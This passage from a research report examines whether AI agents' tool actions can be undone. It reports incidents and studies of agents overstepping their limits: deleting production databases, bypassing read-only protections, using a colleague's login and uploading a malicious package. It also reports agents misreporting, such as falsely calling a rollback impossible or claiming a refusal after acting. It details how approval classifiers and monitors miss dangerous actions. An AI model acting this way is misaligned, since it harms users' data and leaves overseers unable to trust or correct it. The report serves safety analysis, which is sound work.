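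To compare the labels with the MCP hints, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that deals with the outside world became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if the hints marked them as destructive and R1 if not. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 received a different class from the one in the registry, 85 higher and 33 lower. No combination of hints produces R2, so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison differed.

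If software required approval for tools rated R2 or higher, these differences would change its decision for 61 tools. Software using the hints would ask for approval for 41 tools that are labelled below R2 in the registry, and would run 20 tools without approval that are labelled R2 or higher. Ten of those 20 had hints marking them as read-only but were labelled R4 in the registry. The study did not establish whether the hint or the label was right in each case.

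The registry's labels are uncertain too. Sufi rated 148 tools from a sample of 150, leaving two unrated because there was too little evidence about how they worked. Only 75 ratings matched the registry's, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry labels R1, but Sufi rated only two tools R1. Sufi's ratings and the registry's labels rest on different assumptions about whether an outsider might see a change and who could reverse it.

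The 51% match is not an estimate of the registry's accuracy, because the sample deliberately included every tool from the disputed middle classes, R1 and R2, and relatively few from R0, which covers most of the registry. Sufi is also a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. Ratings of the same tools by several people who couldn't see each other's answers would better show whether the scale is clear enough to use.

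### How the labels work as a gate

Waghmare and Sufi also used their replay of 2,158 recorded runs to compare several rules for when to ask for approval. The session guard in the table is the rule that asks before an agent that has read data contacts a site not on an approved list. Its advantage over asking about every write depends entirely on how it treats reading a web page:

| Rule | Requests for approval in 1,209 runs without an attack | Attack calls stopped, out of 29 |
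|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask about every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Session guard, web reads treated as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 18 |
| Session guard, web reads treated as possible disclosures | 1,904 | 29 |
| Treat every web visit as R4 | 1,911 | 29 |

Treating every web visit as irreversible worked as well as the session guard and caused only seven more requests. The recordings therefore provide little evidence that tracking what the agent has already read helps. The tasks without an attack probably involved few web visits, so the difference in interruptions could be much larger for an agent that spends all day researching online.

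Nearly every rule caused many interruptions. Of the 770 attack-free runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished under the session guard without a request for approval. A guard that interrupts 85% of successful runs would be hard to use, although a list of approved sites or a budget for compensable actions could reduce the interruptions.

### POLAR's search for an undo plan

Instead of giving each tool a fixed class, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have software look for a way to undo a proposed action before the agent carries it out. A person first writes down how each tool that changes something relates to the others, using five tiers. The software then calculates a score for each step:

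| Tier | What the entry records | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly undoes the action | w |
| T2 | The tool can reverse its own effect while a condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool compensates for the action at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | The action has an effect outside the system, such as an email | 0 |

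The weight w, at most 1, is the person's confidence in the entry. A plan's score is the score of its lowest-scoring step. In the main tests, POLAR rejected any plan that scored below 0.80.

Suppose an airline's agent proposes to change the baggage on one reservation and book a new flight for another customer. The baggage change is in T2 with a weight of 0.99, and its condition holds, so it scores 0.99. Cancelling the new flight would lose 25% of its price, so even with full confidence in the entry, the booking scores 1 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.75. The plan scores 0.75, the lower of the two, and POLAR rejects it. Averaging the two scores would have given 0.87, high enough to pass.

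Scoring by the weakest step keeps safe steps from hiding a dangerous one, but the score ignores the amount at stake. If the loss is the share of the price that a customer forfeits, POLAR would refuse a $40 ticket with a $10 cancellation loss and could allow a $4,000 ticket with a $600 loss. Ten bookings that each lose 15% also score the same as one. POLAR adds up losses only to choose between undo plans that have already passed.

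Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They used six language models, mostly small ones. POLAR raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The clearest gains came in the airline tasks, where the four weakest models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest loss was in the shop tasks, where gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

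In the shop, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods because its entries recorded them as having outside effects, though customers may have been entitled to them. A return is also the usual way to undo a purchase, so a gate that blocks irreversible actions can block the remedy for an earlier mistake.

It is also unclear whether the search for an undo plan helped. In another test on the airline tasks, the researchers allowed only T1 entries. The airline had none, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The average score of the model they tested still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when POLAR could use T1 to T3. Weak models may have made so many wrong changes that blocking most of them improved the score. The scores measure whether the agent completed its task, and nobody checked how many blocked actions would have done harm.

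### What correct labels are worth

Zhai and colleagues tested how useful correct labels are. Every tool had a label, and users changed their instructions partway through simulated tasks, such as planning an event. A recovery program used the labels to find the earliest action that conflicted with the new instructions and could not be exactly undone. It compensated for that action where possible and continued from there, keeping the earlier work.

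With the model DeepSeek-V3, the program discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 when the agent undid what it could and started again. The results were of about the same quality, scoring 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, respectively. The program used somewhat more computation than a restart, measured by the amount of text the models processed. Its benefit is therefore that it preserves completed work, which matters most when the discarded steps would take a lot of work to repeat.

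### Shares of tools and shares of calls

Zhai and colleagues also summarise a whole task with a reversibility ratio:

ρ = tools that change nothing or have an exact undo ÷ all tools available for the task

If an agent has 12 tools and nine of them meet this condition, ρ is 0.75. Tools whose effects can only be compensated for count as irreversible. An operator can calculate the ratio before the task starts, and can raise it by removing irreversible tools the agent doesn't need.

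Zhai and colleagues then claim that a run of n calls will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n calls that are costly or impossible to undo. This would be true if the agent called all its tools equally often, but agents rarely do. Suppose an office assistant has ten tools, nine for reading and editing private drafts and one for sending email. Its ρ is 0.9, so by the formula it should send, on average, at least 20 emails in 200 calls. But it might send only one if it spends those calls preparing a single email, or 150 if it is mailing a newsletter.

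A registry in which 21% of the tools are irreversible is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls appeared irreversible, because agents may read dozens of files for every message they send. The two figures also come from different sets of tools and different definitions, so dividing one by the other would not give a meaningful rate of use.

Claude classified about 8,000 of the 998,481 calls in Anthropic's sample as irreversible. For privacy reasons, Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand to check Claude's classifications. If Claude had wrongly marked 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the 8,000 would be mistakes. Claude could also have marked some irreversible calls as reversible.

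The sample may not represent the tasks that people give agents. Anthropic drew individual calls at random, so a programming task with hundreds of file edits had far more chances to appear than a task with three calls. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample. The calls came from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic could not link them into complete sessions.

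A low share of calls can still mean that many tasks include an irreversible action. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55

Real calls are not independent. A task that sends one email may well send several, while an agent that only edits code may send none. The share of tasks with at least one irreversible action would be more useful to an operator, but it cannot be calculated from Anthropic's data.

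### Why a tool's name is not enough

A tool is a template for many possible calls, and planning researchers have found that templates are harder to classify than individual actions. According to Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026), it is not obvious how to define reversibility for templates, and some of the resulting checks are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case. At least four things besides a tool's name can change whether a call to it is reversible.

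The arguments are the easiest to check. A tool that writes files may create a new file or overwrite the only copy of an old one. Waghmare and Sufi's software first gives a tool the class of its broadest effect, then lowers the class if the arguments match a rule for a safer use. The rule has to match a form known to be safe, because looking for dangerous words is unreliable. For example, a database query that starts with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that deletes data. The registry's reviewers made a similar mistake when the AI assistant proposed R0 for a browser search tool and missed an option that saves the results to a file.

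The software gave the expected class in all 738 checks of these rules. But the expected classes came from the same rules, so the checks confirm only that the software follows them.

Whether a message is a private note or a disclosure depends on where it is sent. An agent can use the same tool to email a contract to its user's own mailbox, to the client or to a competitor. Checking the address helps only if the software can identify who has access to it. An internal mailing list may include an outside consultant, and a shared folder may be open to anyone with the link. The recipient also matters for money transfers, which are easy to send back between two accounts of the same company but may not be when the money goes to a stranger.

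The environment determines which means of recovery exist. When PocketOS lost its database, Railway's dashboard had an undo window for deleted volumes, but its API did not. In the experiments with browser tabs, whether a draft was recovered depended on the page and the browser. An operator can also change the environment. Waghmare and Sufi's software can lower a private file edit to R1 once it has confirmation that a copy exists, and it restores the original class if the copying fails. It does not lower the class of disclosures in this way.

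The sequence of calls is the hardest factor to capture in a label. Suppose a company has an original file and one backup. It can recover from deleting either one by copying the other. An agent that deletes both destroys the data, even though each call would pass a check on its own. The software therefore has to reclassify the second call after the first one runs.

The sequence of actions also matters for disclosure. The programmer Simon Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, which together let an attacker steal data by prompt injection. Model Context Protocol therefore argues that the risk of an email search tool depends on the other tools in the session. Users often combine tools from several servers, so no single maker can foresee every combination. The group working on the hints is considering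 whether software should evaluate some of them while the agent runs.

A fixed label can still be a starting point if the software treats unknown cases as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi recommend that each label also record what the call affects, what information was saved, and who has the authority to restore the earlier state, how, and under what conditions, so that others can test the label. For example, the registry had put Git commits in R1, and the experiment with an unfinished merge showed that the label was missing a condition.

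## How agents misjudge reversibility

Many tools have no reliable label showing whether their actions can be undone, so an agent often has to judge this itself. It can be wrong about the current state of what it is changing, whether a system is live or a test, what side effects a command has, or whether a recovery method exists. These mistakes need different remedies. For example, a better description of a delete command does not help an agent that runs it on the wrong database.

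### Wrong about the current state

The DataTalks.Club agent deleted the course platform because an old state file had replaced the current one. Its command would have been reasonable if the file had listed only the duplicates, as the agent assumed.

A failed command can mislead an agent in the same way. Vanlightly mentions Anurag Gupta, who was trying out Google's Gemini CLI agent in July 2025 when it deleted his files. By Gupta's analysis, the agent tried to create a folder, the command failed, and the agent carried on as if the folder existed. When it moved the files there, Windows renamed each one to the missing folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before. Listing the folders before moving the files would have shown that the new folder didn't exist.

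### Wrong about which system is live

The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment, and some agents in the database study emptied production with a command meant for staging. None of these agents had checked first. More worryingly, models in other cases had plenty of evidence that a system was real but discounted it.

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which attributed the attacks to the models' belief that the targets were simulated. Anthropic later decided that this explanation relied too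 heavily on what the models said they believed.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software store. The store removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Throughout the incident, the model's written reasoning mostly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each tool output, without its context, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded that the system was real in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently during the task.

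Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model decided to upload the package, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It gave up the original route only when a tool output included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Correcting an agent's belief may not be enough, because the agent may accept a risk it has just described.

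The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When replays included signs that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most replays it continued.

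Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the test provides little evidence of what they would do on a real system.

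### Wrong about what a command does

Prisma is a toolkit that programmers use to change the structure of a database. Its "migrate diff" command sounds harmless because it compares two versions of that structure. Some comparisons need a scratch database, called a shadow database, which Prisma wipes without asking at the start of every run, according to its makers. Prisma usually creates this database itself, but many hosting companies do not allow that, so their users have to supply the address of one.

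In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website and let it repair problems on its own. The agent ran a Prisma comparison with the live database's address in the field for the shadow database. Prisma dropped all 22 tables and started rebuilding them from outdated instructions that left out two. The agent then stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, partly from backups. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) bases this account on the developer's Reddit post, which the AI Incident Database also includes in its record.

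The agent may not have known that Prisma wipes the shadow database, or it may have mistaken the live database for a disposable one. Prisma's documentation warns that using the same address for the main and shadow databases might delete all the data, but the warning helps only if the agent reads it before running the command.

Users often have only the agent's own account of what went wrong. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes asking for help with administrator access and then finding the whole database empty. The agent said it had accidentally deleted the tables while trying to reset a password. The report does not show which command deleted the tables.

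### Wrong about recovery: Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service where people build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing it and posting about the results. Fortune (2025) reported that he had put the project under a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change. The agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them.

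During the freeze, the agent deleted the production database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin pressed it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission, according to Tom's Hardware. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He seems to have believed this at first but tried one anyway, and it restored the data.

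Replit's instructions for new users contradicted the agent. According to The Stack, they state that a rollback returns the application to an earlier checkpoint and also reverts "any database changes". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. According to SFist (2025), he also announced better rollback and separate databases for development and production. Separate databases make it harder for an agent to delete an application's live data while still building the application.

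The agent's false statement about recovery could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. Many recovery methods have a deadline, such as Railway's 48 hours for deleted volumes, and an owner who believes the data is gone may let the deadline pass. After a loss, the owner should check the provider's documentation and contact its support team instead of relying on the agent.

The agent's claim to have panicked is weak evidence of why it deleted the data. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, the answers depended on how the question was worded. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its reply was a private note, and in 13% otherwise.

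### AgentAbstain

Incidents show that agents make these mistakes but not how often. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognise when they should not act, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should do what the user asks in the first version of each task, but a single change to the request, the tools or the environment means it should refuse or ask a question in the second. For instance, two records that agreed in the first version might contradict each other in the second.

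An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that chooses at random between acting and refusing scores at most 25% on average. To grade each run, software checked whether the agent had made the critical tool call, and a language model judged the agent's final answer.

The researchers tested 17 models, once on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, while GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. On average, the models got 80.6% of the tasks right where they should act, but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

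The table shows what happened when the agent should have held back. About half the tasks asked only for a report or an analysis, and for these, "acted" means the agent delivered it.

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without refusing or asking a question | 17.8% |
| Acted and did not claim to have refused | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

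Liu and colleagues call the last outcome post-hoc abstention and consider it the most dangerous, because a user who reads that the agent refused has no reason to look for damage. It happened in 115 runs, 17 of them on tasks that asked only for information. GPT-5.1 did this in about a tenth of its runs on tasks that involved a change. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would have left a real traveller without a seat.

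The models were hardly more cautious when a task involved changing something. They refused in 63.0% of those runs, compared with 62.0% of the runs that asked only for information. But the benchmark counts a critical tool call the same way whether or not it is reversible, so it cannot show whether models are more careful with a permanent deletion than with an edit to a draft.

### Hard-to-reverse damage in coding sessions

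In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 recorded sessions of real coding work for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118 such episodes. In 90.5% of them, the mistake only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. In 8.4%, it damaged a system in a way that was easy to reverse.

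Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent finalised a software release without confirmation. In another, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project.

The count of 11 is very uncertain. When the researchers checked 100 of the severity labels, only 64 matched the human experts' verdict. If 1% of the 1,361 episodes labelled easy to reverse were actually hard to reverse, about 14 more cases would more than double the total. The recordings also miss damage that a developer repaired without comment or discovered after the session. They come from developers who shared their sessions publicly, so they are weak evidence about agents in private company systems.

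The low figure also depends on people paying attention. In 91.5% of cases where the recording shows how a problem was resolved, the agent fixed it only after the developer objected. Command-line agents often work with less supervision than agents inside a code editor, and a larger share of the damage they caused was outside the project (7.8% compared with 1.6%).

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested agents in situations that invite them to exceed their instructions. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had another model continue each one, playing the user and making up the tools' replies. This made the test look more like real work than an invented scenario would, and the agent could not cause real damage.

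The researchers ran 900 of these audits across three models and three situations. The models' average scores for overeagerness ranged from 1.38 to 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten audits got the lowest score. The judge's instructions also included a scale for consequences, with high scores for deletions without a backup and messages to outsiders. The low averages for overeagerness do not show how many audits, if any, reached the high end of that scale.

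The rates behind the averages also varied widely between situations. When a file was read-only, the agents tried to get around the protection in 87% to 94% of audits. They used a colleague's login details in only 1% to 6% of the audits that tested for this, although in some of these audits the agent never came across the details. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro opened a request under a colleague's name, which the simulated user said would notify her team. The agent then used her account again to close the request, but that would not have recalled the notification.

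### Why agents find it hard to predict

Agents may misjudge reversibility partly because tool descriptions leave out important effects. It is not clear from the name "migrate diff" that the command wipes a database, and the standard hints for tools do not include whether a call can be undone. Agents do seem to use the information in descriptions. In AgentAbstain, they did best, averaging 67%, when the available tools could not do the job. But none of these studies tested the same tool with both a fuller and a shorter description, so this explanation remains untested.

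Training may also teach agents that destructive actions can be undone. Developers often train agents in simulated environments that they reset after each attempt, so an agent can delete a database and find it intact next time. Testing this explanation would require comparing models trained with and without lasting consequences. Anthropic searched the model's training for the source of Mythos 5's biased reading of evidence and found no single cause. The bias did not increase during training, which suggests that training did not directly reward it. Adding more alignment exercises reduced it. This investigation did not test the effect of resets.

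An agent may discover that an action was irreversible only after taking it, as when it tries to restore a deleted folder and finds no backup. AgentAbstain shows that late evidence does not explain every failure. In its tasks where the warning sign appeared during the work, the agent had already received the warning in a tool's reply in 74% of the failing runs and went ahead anyway. The benchmark cannot test cases where the evidence appears only after the action, because its tasks must let the agent find a reason to stop before it acts.

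Anthropic tested whether an agent's recent actions make it harder for the agent to stop. It inserted a reminder into replays that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns between the reminder and that action. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The other two models Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern.

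### Instructions and reminders

Those replays suggest that a warning works best just before the action. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a coding agent built on this idea. The agent starts with general safety rules and, during long sessions, receives reminders when it has to make a decision. It also logs file changes so that it can roll them back. The paper does not measure whether the reminders prevent damage.

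Lim and Neo measured the effect of a written rule by repeating the audits with the read-only file after adding a project instruction not to edit such files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped bypassing the protection. Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 audits, and in one of them it acknowledged the rule before trying to work around it.

Both experiments tested clear limits on what the agent could touch. But an agent told to consider whether an action is reversible also has to know the answer. Such an instruction might not have helped the agent that used Prisma unless it had prompted the agent to read the documentation.

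### BlackSwan

Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, make the agent look for evidence against its own plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the guests. The agent could confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who had cancelled by message. The researchers' method, BlackSwan, holds back any action that would change something and takes the agent through three steps:

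1. Expect: the agent states what the action should achieve, such as charging everyone who came to dinner.
2. Suspect: it lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, such as a guest who did not come.
3. Test: it checks each suspicion against what it has already seen or by looking up more information, such as the guests' messages.

If the agent confirms any suspicion, it drops the action and drafts another. It has to list its suspicions before it checks any of them, so that it cannot limit itself to ones it can easily dismiss.

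With the model Qwen3.5-27B, BlackSwan succeeded 84.7% of the time on the 417 hardest tasks in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. An agent that acted without checking succeeded 58.4% of the time. The best competing method, which looks for evidence that an action is right, reached 69.8% in its own developers' tests. With the model's extended reasoning switched off, BlackSwan still reached 81.5%, so the gain does not come only from longer thinking. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, BlackSwan scored 12.7 percentage points higher than the same agent without checks.

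These scores measure completed tasks, and an agent can fail a task without doing anything irreversible. BlackSwan also lets an agent take an action when that is the only way to settle a suspicion. This is reasonable for an edit the agent can reverse, but risky for a payment or a deletion. An operator could change the rule so that an unresolved suspicion blocks any action with no known way to undo it.

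BlackSwan must also identify which commands change something. If its software classified "migrate diff" as a harmless comparison, the agent could run it without any check, or even use it to test a suspicion about another command.

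## How human reviewers and automated checks miss irreversible actions

When an agent misjudges an action, an overseer (a person or automated check that reviews actions before they run) may still stop it. The overseer usually sees the command and perhaps the conversation that led to it, but whether the action can be undone often depends on information found in neither.

### The same command in two situations

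A coding agent might propose "git reset --hard", which returns a project's files to their last committed version. The command does nothing if the developer has changed nothing since the last commit, but if the developer has spent the afternoon rewriting a file without committing, it erases that work, and Git normally has no copy of it.

A developer's agent proposes running `git push` to upload a commit that includes a customer list. If the repository is private, three colleagues can see the list and the developer can remove it. If somebody made the repository public last week, strangers may copy the list within minutes.

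*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which even an expert could not tell from the command what it would delete. A user asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". What "clean" deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. In one project it deletes only the build files, and in another it deletes the source code and the entire Git history.

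### A planted command and 1,053 testers

Claude Code used to ask users to approve most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans, so a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action, now makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study comparing users' decisions with the classifier's.

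Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They did coding work in a test environment and knew it was an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also counted the cases in which only one of them objected, which gives the full breakdown:

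| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier did alone. The testers also became less accurate during a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

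The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work, though knowing that it was an evaluation could have made them more careful. Anthropic was also assessing its own product. It gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this study, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, perhaps because a plan gives them more to judge.

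Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, however, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Some dangerous actions, such as opening a company's firewall, are easy to reverse, so none of these figures measures how well anyone recognises an irreversible action. Anthropic's scale for the flagged sessions combines severity and reversibility, from 0 for a fully reversible change to a local file to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company.

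### What the Claude Code classifier sees

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier worked in its original version. Actions that only read files skip it, and so do edits to files inside the project, because developers can review those through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no to blocking the action, and leans towards yes.
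2. If the filter says yes, the model reasons about the action and makes the final decision.

Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had attempted a dangerous action that went beyond its instructions. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Because there were only 52 dangerous cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

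In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push that overwrites the project's history.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes the output because it may contain a prompt injection. But if the agent runs "git status" and finds uncommitted changes, the classifier receives only the command.

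Anthropic has since added some of this missing information. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the classifier now gets the repository's Git status. Before a push, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. These additions cover both Git examples above, but they would not show whether a database has a backup.

Anthropic made these changes while the safety company Apollo Research was testing the classifier with synthetic attacks. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic attributes the drop mainly to the added context, but the figures cover all the changes together, so they do not show how much the Git status helped.

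### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous requests

The classifier did far worse in an independent test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to delete old Git branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Many were deliberately vague about which items the user meant. One request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", which should stop job-dev-4812-a but leave job-dev-4812-s running. The researchers counted an action as unsafe if it affected anything outside the authorised list.

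| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 that changed something | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

The file edits explain part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. When the agent could not find the proper tool for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them, and the classifier never checks such edits. An edit to a project file is usually easy to reverse, but not if another system has already acted on it.

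Even without the file edits, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions. A check has to know who owns the two jobs to tell them apart, and the classifier cannot see the output that would show this. Ji and colleagues stress that the two miss rates are not directly comparable. Their test was built around near-identical targets, while Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later.

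The classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it checked and 32% of the safe ones (second row of the table), so in this test a block was almost no help in telling whether an action was authorised. This is more worrying than the miss rate alone. Repeated attempts at blocked commands inflated the count of false alarms, especially for service restarts. Auto mode still raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%.

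The test used one agent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in April 2026, before Anthropic announced the added context. It measured whether actions were authorised, and many of the unauthorised ones, such as restarting the wrong service, may have been easy to recover from.

### Running the command before approving it

Wu and colleagues built Caper, which shows the overseer what a command does. It runs the command in an isolated container with no network connection and gives a language model a short report of the effects, such as which files changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the container to its earlier state and tells the agent why.

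To test this, the researchers wrote 102 tasks in which carrying out an ordinary request means running a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| What the approving model sees | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | None |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
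| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the model prevented much of the harm by treating nearly every command as suspicious. Predicting the effects prevented more harm but did not make the model less likely to treat harmless commands as suspicious. Seeing the actual effects let it distinguish most of the harmless twins from their dangerous counterparts. Claude Code's auto mode blocked only 3.9% of the harmless twins, but harm still occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers ran it with a classifier model other than Anthropic's, so these figures don't measure the product as sold.

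Caper works best on local files, which are also the easiest to restore. It can reveal and block a command's attempt to contact an outside server, but it cannot do a trial run of a real payment or a message to a customer. A malicious tool might also detect the container and do nothing harmful until it runs elsewhere.

### Explicit rules about deletion

A cheaper approach is to specify more precisely what the check should detect. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested this with decision models, which answer set questions with probabilities rather than text. The study used 2,643 synthetic tool calls and 28 rules, 23 of which covered hazards that a model could judge from the call alone. Beno works for Agent Approve, which is developing a product that uses such rules.

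Each rule started as a one-sentence definition. Beno then added examples of actions that match the rule and of similar actions that do not. On test cases kept separate from the development data, this improved detection for all 23 models in the comparison. The results for Jev 1.14, the model Beno chose for the product, were:

| Measure | Definitions only | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected, rule by rule | 89.3% | 98.2% |
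| False alarms, rule by rule | 2.49% | 0.83% |
| Hazardous actions that no correct rule caught | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Harmless actions interrupted | 77 of 252 (30.6%) | 12 of 252 (4.8%) |

The last figure is much higher than the false-alarm rate for a single rule because a mistake by any of the 23 rules interrupts an action. On 320 new cases, the examples raised Jev's detection rate from 84.6% to 95.6%.

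One of the rules covers permanent deletion. It is easy to apply because it describes types of command, but its boundary differs from the boundary between reversible and irreversible actions:

| Action | Does the permanent-deletion rule apply? | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a folder of downloaded packages | Yes | Usually, by downloading them again |
| Delete database rows that are also in a backup | Yes | Yes, from the backup |
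| Move a file to the trash | No | Yes, until someone empties the trash |
| Overwrite the only copy of a file | No, another rule covers it | No |
| Run "git reset --hard" on uncommitted work | No, another rule covers it | Usually not |

An operator who switched on only this rule would get alarms about replaceable packages but none about the afternoon of work that was lost. The detection rates above combine all 23 rules, so they do not show how well Jev applied this rule.

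Language models wrote the cases and labelled them using the same detailed boundaries that the examples explain. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the examples showing Jev how the labellers interpreted a vague definition. That is still useful to an operator who wants a check to follow a particular policy. Real tool calls may be harder to classify than these cases.

### How many alarms would be correct

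Even a small false-alarm rate matters when irreversible actions are rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 calls would include 80 irreversible ones and 9,920 others. Suppose a check misses 17% of the irreversible calls and raises a false alarm on 0.4% of the rest:

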